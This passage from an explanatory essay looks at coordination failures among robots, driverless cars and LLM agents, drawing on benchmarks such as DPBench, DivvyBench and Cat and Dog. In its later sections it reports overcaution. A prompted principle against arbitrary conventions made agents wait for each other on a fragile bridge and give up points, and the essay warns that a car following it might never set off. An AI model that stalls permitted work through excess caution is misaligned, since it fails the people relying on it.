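In another clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles. The second person widens the gap. The robot's steering wheel spins one way and then the other, and the robot finally goes around the end of the queue, where the third person has to step aside. The people offered it the gap twice, and it gave no sign of accepting or refusing. It had also misjudged the gap, which was part of a queue and led only to the café counter.

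The robots moved around without trouble much of the time, and the researchers picked clips that showed the difficulties. Cleaning robots are also simpler than driverless taxis. The clips are still good evidence that avoiding collisions and being understandable are separate skills, because the robots avoided collisions but people could not tell what they were about to do. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) makes a related argument that cars will have to interact with people to drive reliably in cities, instead of falling back on a passive stop.

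### Lights, displays and sounds

A driverless car could use a lamp or a screen to signal what a driver would signal with a wave. Researchers call these devices external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs, and they range from coloured light bands to written messages. People tend to like them. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study in which people took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist, external displays raised the average trust rating from 2.97 to 3.72 and the rating for how understandable the vehicles were from 3.11 to 3.93. Higher trust is good only if the cars are trustworthy, so it matters more whether the displays help people make better decisions.

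Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, set up such a test at the University of Leeds. Participants in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a single-lane road with a red traffic light further along. A car approached at 30 mph and began to brake when it was 40 metres away. In 80% of trials it stopped 3 metres short of the participant, and in the rest it drove past, braking for the queue at the light. Participants had to decide whether to cross in front of it.

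The car braked at 2.43 metres per second squared when it was yielding and 1.52 when it was not. After one second of braking, the speeds in the two cases would differ by only about 3 km/h, which gave participants little to judge by. The car showed either no light, a slowly pulsing cyan band around the windscreen, or flashing headlights. The lights came on whenever the car braked, whether or not it was yielding, and nobody told the participants what the lights meant.

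Many people stepped out as soon as the gap opened, and many others waited until the car had almost stopped. The revealing cases are those in between, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and still braking. The analysis covers 29 people, and the figures are percentages of trials:

| People who stepped out while the car was 6–39 m away | No light | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
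| Car was yielding to them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car was braking for the traffic light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

With no light, people were about twice as likely to step out when the car was yielding as when it wasn't, because they could tell from its braking. Flashing headlights made them more likely to cross in both cases, but the ratio stayed the same, so the flash didn't help them tell whether the car was yielding. It also led to more collisions than the pulsing band, though people became more cautious as the trials went on.

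The experiment shows what happens when a familiar signal is wrong in one case out of five. It is not evidence against external lights in general, because a light that came on only when the car was yielding would have been more informative. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) had already tested how people respond when a familiar signal fails. In that study, 60 people each made 50 crossings in a simulator. The display normally accompanied a yielding car, but it deliberately failed in two of the trials. Lee and colleagues report that in earlier research of this kind, about 30% of pedestrians who had grown used to a display collided with the car when it signalled that it would yield and then did not.

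The wording of a message matters too, especially when there are several cars. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 45 people crossing a virtual four-lane street. Some cars displayed advice, such as "Walk", and others described what they were doing, such as "Braking". The descriptions took more attention and distracted people more, but the advice led to more misjudgements when a car in another lane was yielding and the car the pedestrian had to deal with was not.

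A plausible reason is that "Braking" concerns one car, whereas "Walk" sounds like a statement about the whole road, even though the car displaying it controls only its own lane. The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport, so they may have understood the displays better than most pedestrians would. Children and older people could find the mixture of messages harder to understand.

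Sound has the same difficulty, because its meaning depends on what has just happened. Pelikan and Jung worked with self-driving shuttle buses that kept braking unnecessarily when people came close. They tested sounds first as voice-overs on videos of the buses, then in live traffic, with a person secretly playing the sounds. A pedestrian who hears one has to ask, "Why that now?" The same sound could be a warning or a request to move, depending on where the pedestrian is standing and what the bus did a second earlier.

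The alternative is to make the movement itself easier to read. A robot can take a curved path that shows early on which side it will pass, even if a straight line would be shorter. Brown and colleagues note that most research on how robots should move among people has been done in simulations and laboratories. For cars, a light cannot make up for braking as if to yield and then driving on. The Leeds and KIT experiments suggest getting the braking right first and adding a light where the braking could still have several explanations.

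### What a wave commits people to

Software that recognises gestures can label a raised hand as a wave, but a car also has to know what the person has agreed to do. A pedestrian at the kerb who raises a hand to a slowing car may mean "thank you" and be about to step into the road, or may mean "go ahead" and intend to stay put. A car that cannot tell these meanings apart may wrongly predict where the pedestrian will go.

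The commitment can also have conditions. The family in *The Halting Problem* waved to show that they would wait while the car passed, but they did not agree to wait indefinitely. After 11 seconds beside a stationary car, they had good reason to think that the arrangement had changed. A car that detected the wave and treated it as a permanent commitment would still have moved off into them.

Nor can people give away what belongs to someone else. A driver who waves a pedestrian across a four-lane road can promise only that their own car will stay still, just as a display reading "Walk" cannot hold back the car in the next lane. At the three-car junction, a driver can give up priority only over the one car that has to wait for them. (A police officer's signal is an exception, since it binds drivers who never agreed to anything.)

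A signal may carry less weight in law than it does among drivers. Lee and colleagues point out that flashing the headlights is not a legally acceptable way to give way in the UK, although drivers commonly use and understand it. In Germany, the drivers must first reach an understanding, so an unanswered flash is not enough. A cautious automated car could treat a flash as an offer, begin to move slowly, and continue only if the other car stays put. The slow start would show the other driver that the car had accepted, and would leave time to stop if the car had misread the flash.

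This works only if one side offers and the other accepts. Strelau and colleagues warn that if an automated car always stops as a precaution and meets a driver who also wants to yield, both will come to a standstill.

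## Why agents that reason alike get stuck

Two automated cars can also stop for each other, and identical software may make this more likely. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from 15 November 2024 in which four driverless Waymo cars got stuck around an Amazon van. Two stood behind the van. A third, coming the other way, had apparently tried to pass the van and stopped, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a simpler case, in which two Waymos met on a street with room for only one car. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past, which is closer to a livelock than a deadlock.

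Videos like these can't show why the cars stopped. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said another standoff happened because two of its cars had touched at low speed while turning round in a dead-end street, so those cars weren't just waiting for each other to go first. The AI expert Banafa told California Insider that cars designed to avoid risk can become indecisive in tight spots because each acts independently to stay safe. Cars that run the same program can also be expected to get stuck for a more general reason.

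A program without randomness does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. If two cars run copies of it and each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, they will both go or both wait. A cleverer program may work out that the other car is running a copy and that one of them should go while the other waits, but nothing in the scene determines which one it should be, so if it decides to wait, the copy does too.

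Real cars never see exact mirror images. In the 2024 video, the van stood in front of only one pair of cars, which could have settled who went first. But such a difference helps only if both cars notice it and draw the same conclusion. LLM agents can come much closer to perfect symmetry because the software around them can give each one the same description, word for word.

### The most that chance can do

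Chance can lead identical agents to act differently. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 it almost never does.

There is a limit to how much this helps. Suppose *N* agents each pick one of *K* options at the same moment, and they all need different ones. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if the agents choose independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that they all differ is at most

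(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

The agents do best if they make every option equally likely, because if they favour one, two of them are more likely to pick it. The formula follows from adding one agent at a time. The first can pick any option. The second avoids the first one's choice with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on.

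For two cars that can go or wait, *N* and *K* are both 2, so the limit is one half per round. To check this, suppose each car goes with probability *p*. Exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. The drivers in the earlier go-or-wait game reached only 34%, because the risk of a crash made them go less often.

At those odds both cars also go in a quarter of the rounds, so the method makes sense only if "going" means something harmless, such as rolling forward half a metre. Two cars that keep trying need two rounds on average, and about 3% of pairs are still stuck after five. The highest possible chance of success in a single round falls quickly with more agents. Five agents splitting five jobs will each take a different one at most 3.8% of the time.

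The limit holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the agents choose independently and with the same probabilities. An agent that sees another's choice before making its own isn't choosing independently, and a different role or position can give an agent different probabilities. The limit doesn't apply when agents need to match instead of differ, because they can all pick the same option every time.

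### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard test of this problem is a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other. All four of Coffman's conditions for a deadlock then hold.

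*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has LLM agents play the dining philosophers. Each agent knows only what it is holding and whether the forks beside it are free. At each step it can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the forks then return to the table. The agents are instructed to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as they can between them, and share the meals fairly.

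In the main comparison, five copies of one model played together for 20 or 30 runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock:

| | All act at once | All act at once, with one message per step | One acts after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |
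| Random play | 13.3% | – | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program choosing its moves at random. Four of the five models were clearly worse than random, but the difference for GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. With so few runs, its true deadlock rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and the rate for random play could be from 5% to 30%.

In a three-seat game, three copies of GPT-5.2 each saw two free forks and decided to follow a "consistent order" by taking the right one first. This is close to Coffman's fixed order for requesting resources, but that solution orders the forks themselves, for example by numbering them and having everyone take the lower number first. One philosopher then has to reach the opposite way from the rest, which prevents a circle in which each waits for a neighbor's fork. "Right first" means a different fork for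 each philosopher, so it creates that circle instead of preventing it.

The agents also had little chance to recover, because the benchmark's original rules ended a run as soon as everyone held exactly one fork, so nobody could then put one back. The rates for simultaneous play therefore measure how often agents get into a deadlock, not whether they could have escaped it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a different problem when the agents acted in turn. Each agent could now see what the previous ones had done, and three of the five models never deadlocked, but Claude failed in 60% of runs. It spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini. In the failed runs, the agents alternated between waiting and unproductive attempts to take forks. No agent ever held two forks or put one down, so the run timed out. Like the driverless cars that hesitate at four-way stops, an agent can see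 that it could act and still leave the first move to another. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that a prompt discouraging waiting would help, but they did not try one.

### What broke the deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most. Five agents again acted at once, with 20 runs for each change and 30 for the two comparison rows at the top:

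| Change | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt giving an order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |

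One round of messages barely helped because the messages had the same symmetry problem as the moves. All the agents wrote at the same time, without knowing what the others were writing. In the original experiments, messages also arrived one step late, so by the time a neighbour read that an agent would take its left fork, the agent had already acted, and agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. With three rounds of messages before anyone moved, the agents could answer one another and settle on different plans, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model.

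The ordering prompt gave each philosopher a number. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones took the left. Some neighbours then reached for the same fork, and whoever missed it waited with empty hands, leaving another fork free. Agents ate the most meals under this rule, but the meals were shared least equally because the same seats benefited every time. Telling agents to wait now and then also prevented deadlock, but they ate less than half as much as with the ordering rule, because random pauses waste time even when nobody is in the way.

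Adding more philosophers also helped. With ten at the table, the deadlock rate fell to 10%, because a deadlock occurs only if every philosopher holds exactly one fork, and a single agent that does something different can prevent that.

These results changed the paper's conclusion. The first version, from February 2026, tested three models and concluded that language models struggle to coordinate when they act simultaneously. It also warned that messages could make things worse and recommended outside help such as locks or turn-taking. The revised version adds random play, two more models and the changes in the table. It concludes that the failure comes from the setup around the model, in which identical agents must commit before anything distinguishes them. It also drops the games with three philosophers, because even random play deadlocked in about 60% of them.

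The revised conclusion fits the Gemini results but goes a little too far. GPT-5.2 and Gemini deadlocked at very different rates under the same arrangement, so the choice of model matters too. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tried the remedies on only one model, and no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to today's models.

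### Why it doesn't help to predict a copy

Agents can try to avoid collisions by predicting what the others will do and choosing accordingly. This use of what psychologists call theory of mind works well if the other agent thinks differently, but it can fail if both reason the same way. Suppose two copies of an agent see the same list of coloured balls, with red at the top, and each wants a ball to itself. Each expects the other to take red, so both reach for blue and collide. If each then expects the other to try blue again, both switch to red. Thinking another step ahead changes which ball they both choose, but they still collide.

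Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench to measure this. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, which are balls on a table, areas to survey or rooms to search. They choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both do. An episode succeeds only if the team takes all eight. Both agents ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with identical prompts except for a line calling one the leader and the other the follower.

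| Success rate over 150 episodes per setting | Every target needs one agent | Every target needs both | Four of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predicting the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Prediction helped when the agents had to split up but hurt when they had to meet. The predictions explain some of this. When the agents had to pick the same target, each guessed the other's choice correctly more than 90% of the time, but they hardly needed to predict in that case. When they had to pick different targets, they guessed correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing the other's earlier moves did not improve their guesses.

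Theory of Scene is a prompt that has each agent answer questions about the task instead of guessing what the other agent is thinking. The agent decides whether the roles already divide up the work, and whether each target needs both agents at once, only one, or one after the other. It then arranges the targets in an order that the other agent could also work out from the scene. If a target needs both agents, each agent goes for the first one in that order. If targets need only one, each agent takes the share that goes with its role. For example, the leader might take the first half of the list and the follower the second.

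The agents that relied on prediction had the same role labels as those using Theory of Scene, so the labels alone do not explain the rise from 71.1% to 99.6%. But Theory of Scene still needed them. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description and set the temperature to 0, success on targets that needed one agent fell to 0.7%, while success on targets that needed both stayed at 100%. Raising the temperature to 1 increased success on one-agent targets to only 11.3%. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised it to 92.7% at temperature 0, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. This is the clearest evidence in the study that good reasoning cannot replace a difference between the agents.

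Two programs that picked at random from the remaining targets would finish without a wasted step only 27% of the time, but with ten steps they would finish about 98% of the time. The language models finished far less often, even at a high temperature, because they kept preferring the same targets. However, random picking would almost always fail when both agents had to choose the same target. Theory of Scene's main achievement is that the same prompt works in both cases.

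Another experiment shows why that is hard. Yuan and colleagues reversed the list of targets for one of the agents. Agents that simply chose the most useful action now started from opposite ends, so their success at splitting up rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, but their success at meeting fell from 96.7% to zero. Agents using Theory of Scene still met in 93.3% of episodes, often by sorting the targets alphabetically, which gave them a shared focal point.

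The near-perfect scores deserve some caution. The 150 episodes in each setting repeat just three scenes, and the researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning. The prompt also tells the agents to divide targets by role and to converge on the first one in the order. This makes it close to a convention supplied from outside, like the fork-ordering rule, although the agents have to work out how it applies to a new scene.

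Agents that divide resources the same way can also make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues tested five agents in a game where they harvest from a shared pool that doubles after each round, up to 100 units. With Theory of Scene, the pool survived for 85% of a 12-round game on average, compared with 32% for agents that predicted one another. In longer games it sometimes collapsed in a single round, because the agents split the whole pool instead of the half that would grow back.

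### Ten guesses and one total

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied a game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents have no labels and can't see what the others guessed or how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 57. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. The group can reach 57 if seven agents guess 6 and three guess 5, but all ten have received the same feedback and have the same reason to move. Earlier research that Riedl cites found that groups of people reliably solve this game by settling into complementary roles. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved it only 11% of the time and mostly swung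 back and forth.

Alibaba's Qwen3 did better, at 51%, but its agents sometimes failed to produce a guess. One reasoned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, that guesses had to be whole numbers, and that it should therefore reread the instructions. It did not account for the possibility that the total had changed because the others had changed their guesses. Other agents did, but they kept trying to work out what the others would do without reaching an answer. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". It persisted even at a temperature of 1, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words.

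Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating a guess more than once. This stops the endless reasoning and gives the other agents something stable to adjust to, much as one of two people trying to pass in a corridor has to stand still. It would not help if all ten agents did it at once, because the total would never change.

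Giving each agent an invented personality also helped some models. Each agent saw only its own persona, which had a name, age, occupation and set of values. In 100 games per condition, the personas raised Qwen3's success rate from 51% to 71% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 60% to 75%, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.1. In tests with GPT-4.1, it did not matter which personas a group had. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, Qwen3's success rate fell to 58% and Gemini's to 71%.

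### A pause, a difference or a short exchange

People use similar methods, but they have an advantage because no two people are exact copies. One driver usually reacts a fraction of a second sooner, and the other sees the car move and stays put. Two copies of a program may need to add a random pause to get the same effect. Cars that start together, stop together and then wait for the same fixed time will start together again. The pause also has to vary by more than the time a car needs to notice that the other has moved, or both will set off before either can react. The drawback, as with the philosophers, is that cars sometimes wait when they could have gone.

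A visible difference works faster, because the parties can act on it immediately. The lay-by beside one of two cars is such a difference, as are the label "leader" and the number on a fork. A private difference, such as a persona, can be enough when any spread of choices will do, as in the guessing game. At a narrow gap, though, it may leave each driver believing that they are the one who should wait.

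A short exchange creates a difference between agents that had none. Two people who say "after you" at the same moment are stuck in the same way as the agents with one round of messages. People normally get past this by taking turns to speak, so that one makes an offer and the other answers it. LLM agents could do the same if the software let them write one after another, and this might take fewer messages than three simultaneous rounds.

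An even simpler solution could work for cars that belong to one company. The company could number its cars and have the lower number go first when nothing else settles the order, provided that the cars could exchange numbers. With this rule, the two Waymos in the side street would not have needed to edge back and forth. Cars from different developers have no shared numbering, so the rule would not have helped in Austin in October 2026, when a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another on a narrow street, as 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) reported.

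## Coordinating with strangers who share no convention

Human drivers who have never met have no shared numbering either, but they often have a convention that settles who goes first. The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the standard account of how conventions work. One of its examples is the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because if both rang, both lines were engaged. The convention in Oberlin was that the original caller rang back.

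For Lewis, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if almost everyone in a group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Everyone must also know all this about everyone else, and some other pattern must have been possible that would have worked too. In Oberlin, for example, the person who had answered could have been the one to ring back.

A focal point can work the first time people face a problem because it depends only on what stands out, whereas a convention depends on what people have done before. A focal point can become a convention. For example, two people who once found each other at Grand Central will go back there next time because it worked. A law gives people a reason to comply even if nobody else does, because it comes from an authority that can punish them. Driving on the right is both a law and a convention in most countries.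 If every other driver switched to the left, the law would be unchanged, but the convention would be gone and keeping right would be dangerous.

Many conventions that drivers use at a narrow gap aren't set by law, such as the British habit of flashing the headlights to let another driver go first. A newcomer can't work out such a convention by reasoning alone. Even a clever visitor will misread the flash if it means "I'm coming through" where they come from.

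### Why testing an agent against itself is misleading

AI researchers study the newcomer's problem as zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement on the task. Developers can easily miss the problem because a private convention works perfectly in self-play, where an agent is tested with a copy of itself. The convention fails only in cross-play, where the agent is tested with an independently developed partner.

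Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They assumed that developers could agree on a general method in advance, but not on how to play any particular game. Their method trains an agent not to rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Suppose two players win only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play tends to settle on one of the nine, and two agents that do so separately will match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. An other-play agent treats the nine as interchangeable and pulls the tenth, because it is the only one that a stranger could also single out.

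By design, this reasoning leaves out what the levers look like. If one of the nine were painted red, two people would probably both pull that one and do slightly better. LLM agents read a description of the game in words, so they might also be able to use such cues.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in very simple games. Their prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it. In the main game, Cat and Dog, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Her partner Bob is behind a wall and has to name the animal. Alice moves first and has four options:

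- Bail out, which ends the game with 1 point.
- Remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal.
- Turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.

Bob can then name an animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bail out for half a point. The players share one score. Removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5 points. Using the light can earn the full 10, but only if both players take "on" to mean the same animal.

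Let *q* be the probability that they do. If Bob always guesses, signalling scores 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, or 20*q* − 10, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 75%. Two strangers with no reason to favour either meaning have a *q* of 50% and would average zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

Bob needs less confidence than Alice. Once Alice has used the light, he can no longer get the sure 5 points, so he must choose between guessing and taking half a point for bailing out. Guessing is better if 20*q* − 10 is more than 0.5, or *q* is above 52.5%. If Bob is 60% sure of what the light means, he is right to guess, even though Alice should not have used it.

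When different models played each other, they scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. It chose "on" to mean the cat, because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog, because a light is an active warning. It did not consider bailing out.

Gemini used the same code every time, so it did well with a copy of itself. Other models had no stable code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in Alice's position 100 times, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B consistently turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Possibly the model starts afresh each time and uses "on" as a natural sign for whatever animal it sees.

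Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made this worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It behaved as if a copy would certainly understand, but it had no consistent code for the copy to share.

### Programs written in advance

The agents described so far choose each move as they play. Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write a program in advance that could play either role. They collected six programs from each model and tested them in three ways. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog:

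| Model that wrote the program | Program playing both roles | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

A developer who ran only the first test would wrongly think the problem was solved. The middle column shows that even the same model can choose differently from one attempt to the next. The figures for each model are rough, because six programs make only three separate pairs. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were the most consistent, but they did worst with other models. On average, programs by different models failed 51% of the time, about as often as if Bob had tossed a coin.

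Many programs relied on some kind of order. Some matched the cat, as the first animal, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched the cat with "off". Alphabetical order depends on the language, so it is less neutral than it looks. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### More capable models are not reliably better

Some models scored lower when they reasoned more. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points in Cat and Dog at low reasoning effort and 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

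Higher effort led some larger models to choose the safe move more often. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 never made the safe move of removing the wall at low effort, but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two small models that are much weaker at mathematics and coding, played the safe strategy in both roles. These figures don't show how a model would do with a real partner, and a model that could predict its partner's code would be right to signal.

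### Nine games and a tunnel

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each play nine games move by move with a copy of itself, and judged that both models failed too often in seven of them. Their standard was strict because they wanted almost no failures in such simple games. Failure rates in those seven ranged from 4% to 53%. Since the partners were copies rather than strangers, the results show general trouble with coordination more than a clash of conventions.

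The models passed a game with five identical levers, which each player saw in a different order. The standard was low, since a pair needed to match only once in ten rounds. They also passed the game that most resembles a narrow street, in which two players start at opposite ends of a five-tile tunnel and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one player, and if both try to enter it at once, neither moves. Each turn deducts a point, and the fastest crossing scores −5. Two copies of Grok averaged −5.6 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9, with one failure in 50 games.

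Programs written by different models failed in the tunnel 17% of the time. For example, according to the explanations that came with their programs, Claude Opus 4.5 decided that the player heading right should wait, while GPT-5.2 decided that this player should go first. Either rule would have worked if both programs had used it. With different rules, both players wait if Claude's program is heading right, which is a deadlock. If they change ends, both keep trying to enter the middle tile and neither gets in, which is a livelock.

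Hayler and colleagues modelled the tunnel on a 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage. They think such caution works well only with human drivers, who will usually take the initiative. They expect similar failures on real roads if language models write the driving software. That is plausible, but a real street gives cars more information than five tiles do.

### When words do carry a shared meaning

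Words and labels sometimes give strangers enough to coordinate. In one card game, each of two players holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player can choose B, which guarantees 8 points if the second player responds sensibly, or use A and C to signal which card they hold. Signalling can earn 10 points but may earn nothing if the players use different codes. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. An other-play agent would have treated the two codes as interchangeable and chosen B for 8 points.

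The agents also did well at a hinting game that relies on everyday reasoning. A hinter shows one card from their hand to point the guesser to a target card in the guesser's hand. Agents choosing move by move matched the average score of human players and mostly gave the hints people would give. But they sometimes failed in ways people are unlikely to. In one game, the target was 1B and the hinter showed a 1B, but GPT-5.4, the guesser, chose 1A because it had devised an elaborate code in which the hinter's card meant something else.

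Cues can also conflict. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its programs. Both choices are easy to defend, but the two models score nothing together because they pick different levers.

A real human convention can cause the same trouble if only one side follows it. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on one another's hints. Experienced players usually hint only at cards that will be useful later. In a small version of the game, Gemini hinted at two cards to draw attention to the one its partner had just picked up. GPT-5.2 assumed Gemini was following the human convention and that both cards were safe to play. It played the wrong one and lost the game.

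### A written principle and its cost

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to include in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version is a plain-English form of the idea behind other-play, under which an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To check, the agent asks whether a different, equivalent signal would have worked as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles.

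When four models were given the principle in a rerun of Cat and Dog, every pair solved the game by removing the wall every time, scoring exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games was less reliable. Pairs of different models averaged about 4.8, up from 2.9 without any help, but individual pairs ranged from −1 to 7. Each pair played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

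The results in other games were mixed. The table compares average scores with and without the principle:

| Game | Two copies of Grok: without | Two copies of Grok: with | Programs by different models: without | Programs by different models: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog (safe option: 5) | −0.8 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten-round version (safe option: 50) | 95.8 | 50.0 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Card game with A, B and C (safe option: 8) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
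| Fragile bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Narrow tunnel (best possible: −5) | −5.6 | −5.9 | −21.8 | −16.0 |

The ten-round version shows the main drawback. It replaces the animals with coloured levers and the light with two shapes. A code that is arbitrary in the first round need not stay arbitrary, because the partners can see the result and keep whatever worked. For a harder version, Gemini worked out a plan in which Alice uses a fixed code from the start. Bob opts out of the first round for half a point, then learns the right answer, which shows him what the signal meant. The remaining nine rounds earn 10 points each, for a total of 90.5. Agents that followed the principle gave up points to reveal the answer in every round, and Grok's average fell from 95.8 to 50.

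Improvised cooperation depends on forming a convention during the interaction. Two drivers who meet every morning on the same lane may have no rule on the first day, but by the end of the week they know who pulls in to let the other pass. An agent that refuses every arbitrary pattern would never form such a convention.

Still, the copies of Grok lost more by following the principle than strangers would. Without it, programs written by different models scored only 25.5 over the ten rounds, about half of what they would have got by playing safe throughout. One matched shapes and levers in the order the prompt listed them, another matched them alphabetically, and a third used one shape for "same as last time" and the other for "changed". Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution better than this kind of failure. That seems right for a single meeting where a mistake would do serious harm,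 but less so when partners will meet again and early mistakes do little harm.

The rule against arbitrary conventions also did harm in the card game, where the models already shared a code. Judging by the scores, Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs seem to have switched to the safe option while some of the others kept signalling. Such a rule helps only if agents can tell which conventions their partners share.

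In the fragile bridge game, caution caused deadlocks. Two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, and a collapse takes 1,000 points off the score. Without the principle, the bridge collapsed in about 7 of Grok's 50 games, judging by the average score. With it, the bridge never collapsed, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to step on first. The principle discourages going first because the partner could just as well have taken that role. A car that followed the principle too strictly on a narrow street might never set off.

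A better text may reduce these problems. Hayler and colleagues had language models propose and test many versions, and the best one was about two-thirds shorter than their handwritten one. It favours actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have. Grok did better with it than with the handwritten version, and other models improved modestly.

### Building a code during the task

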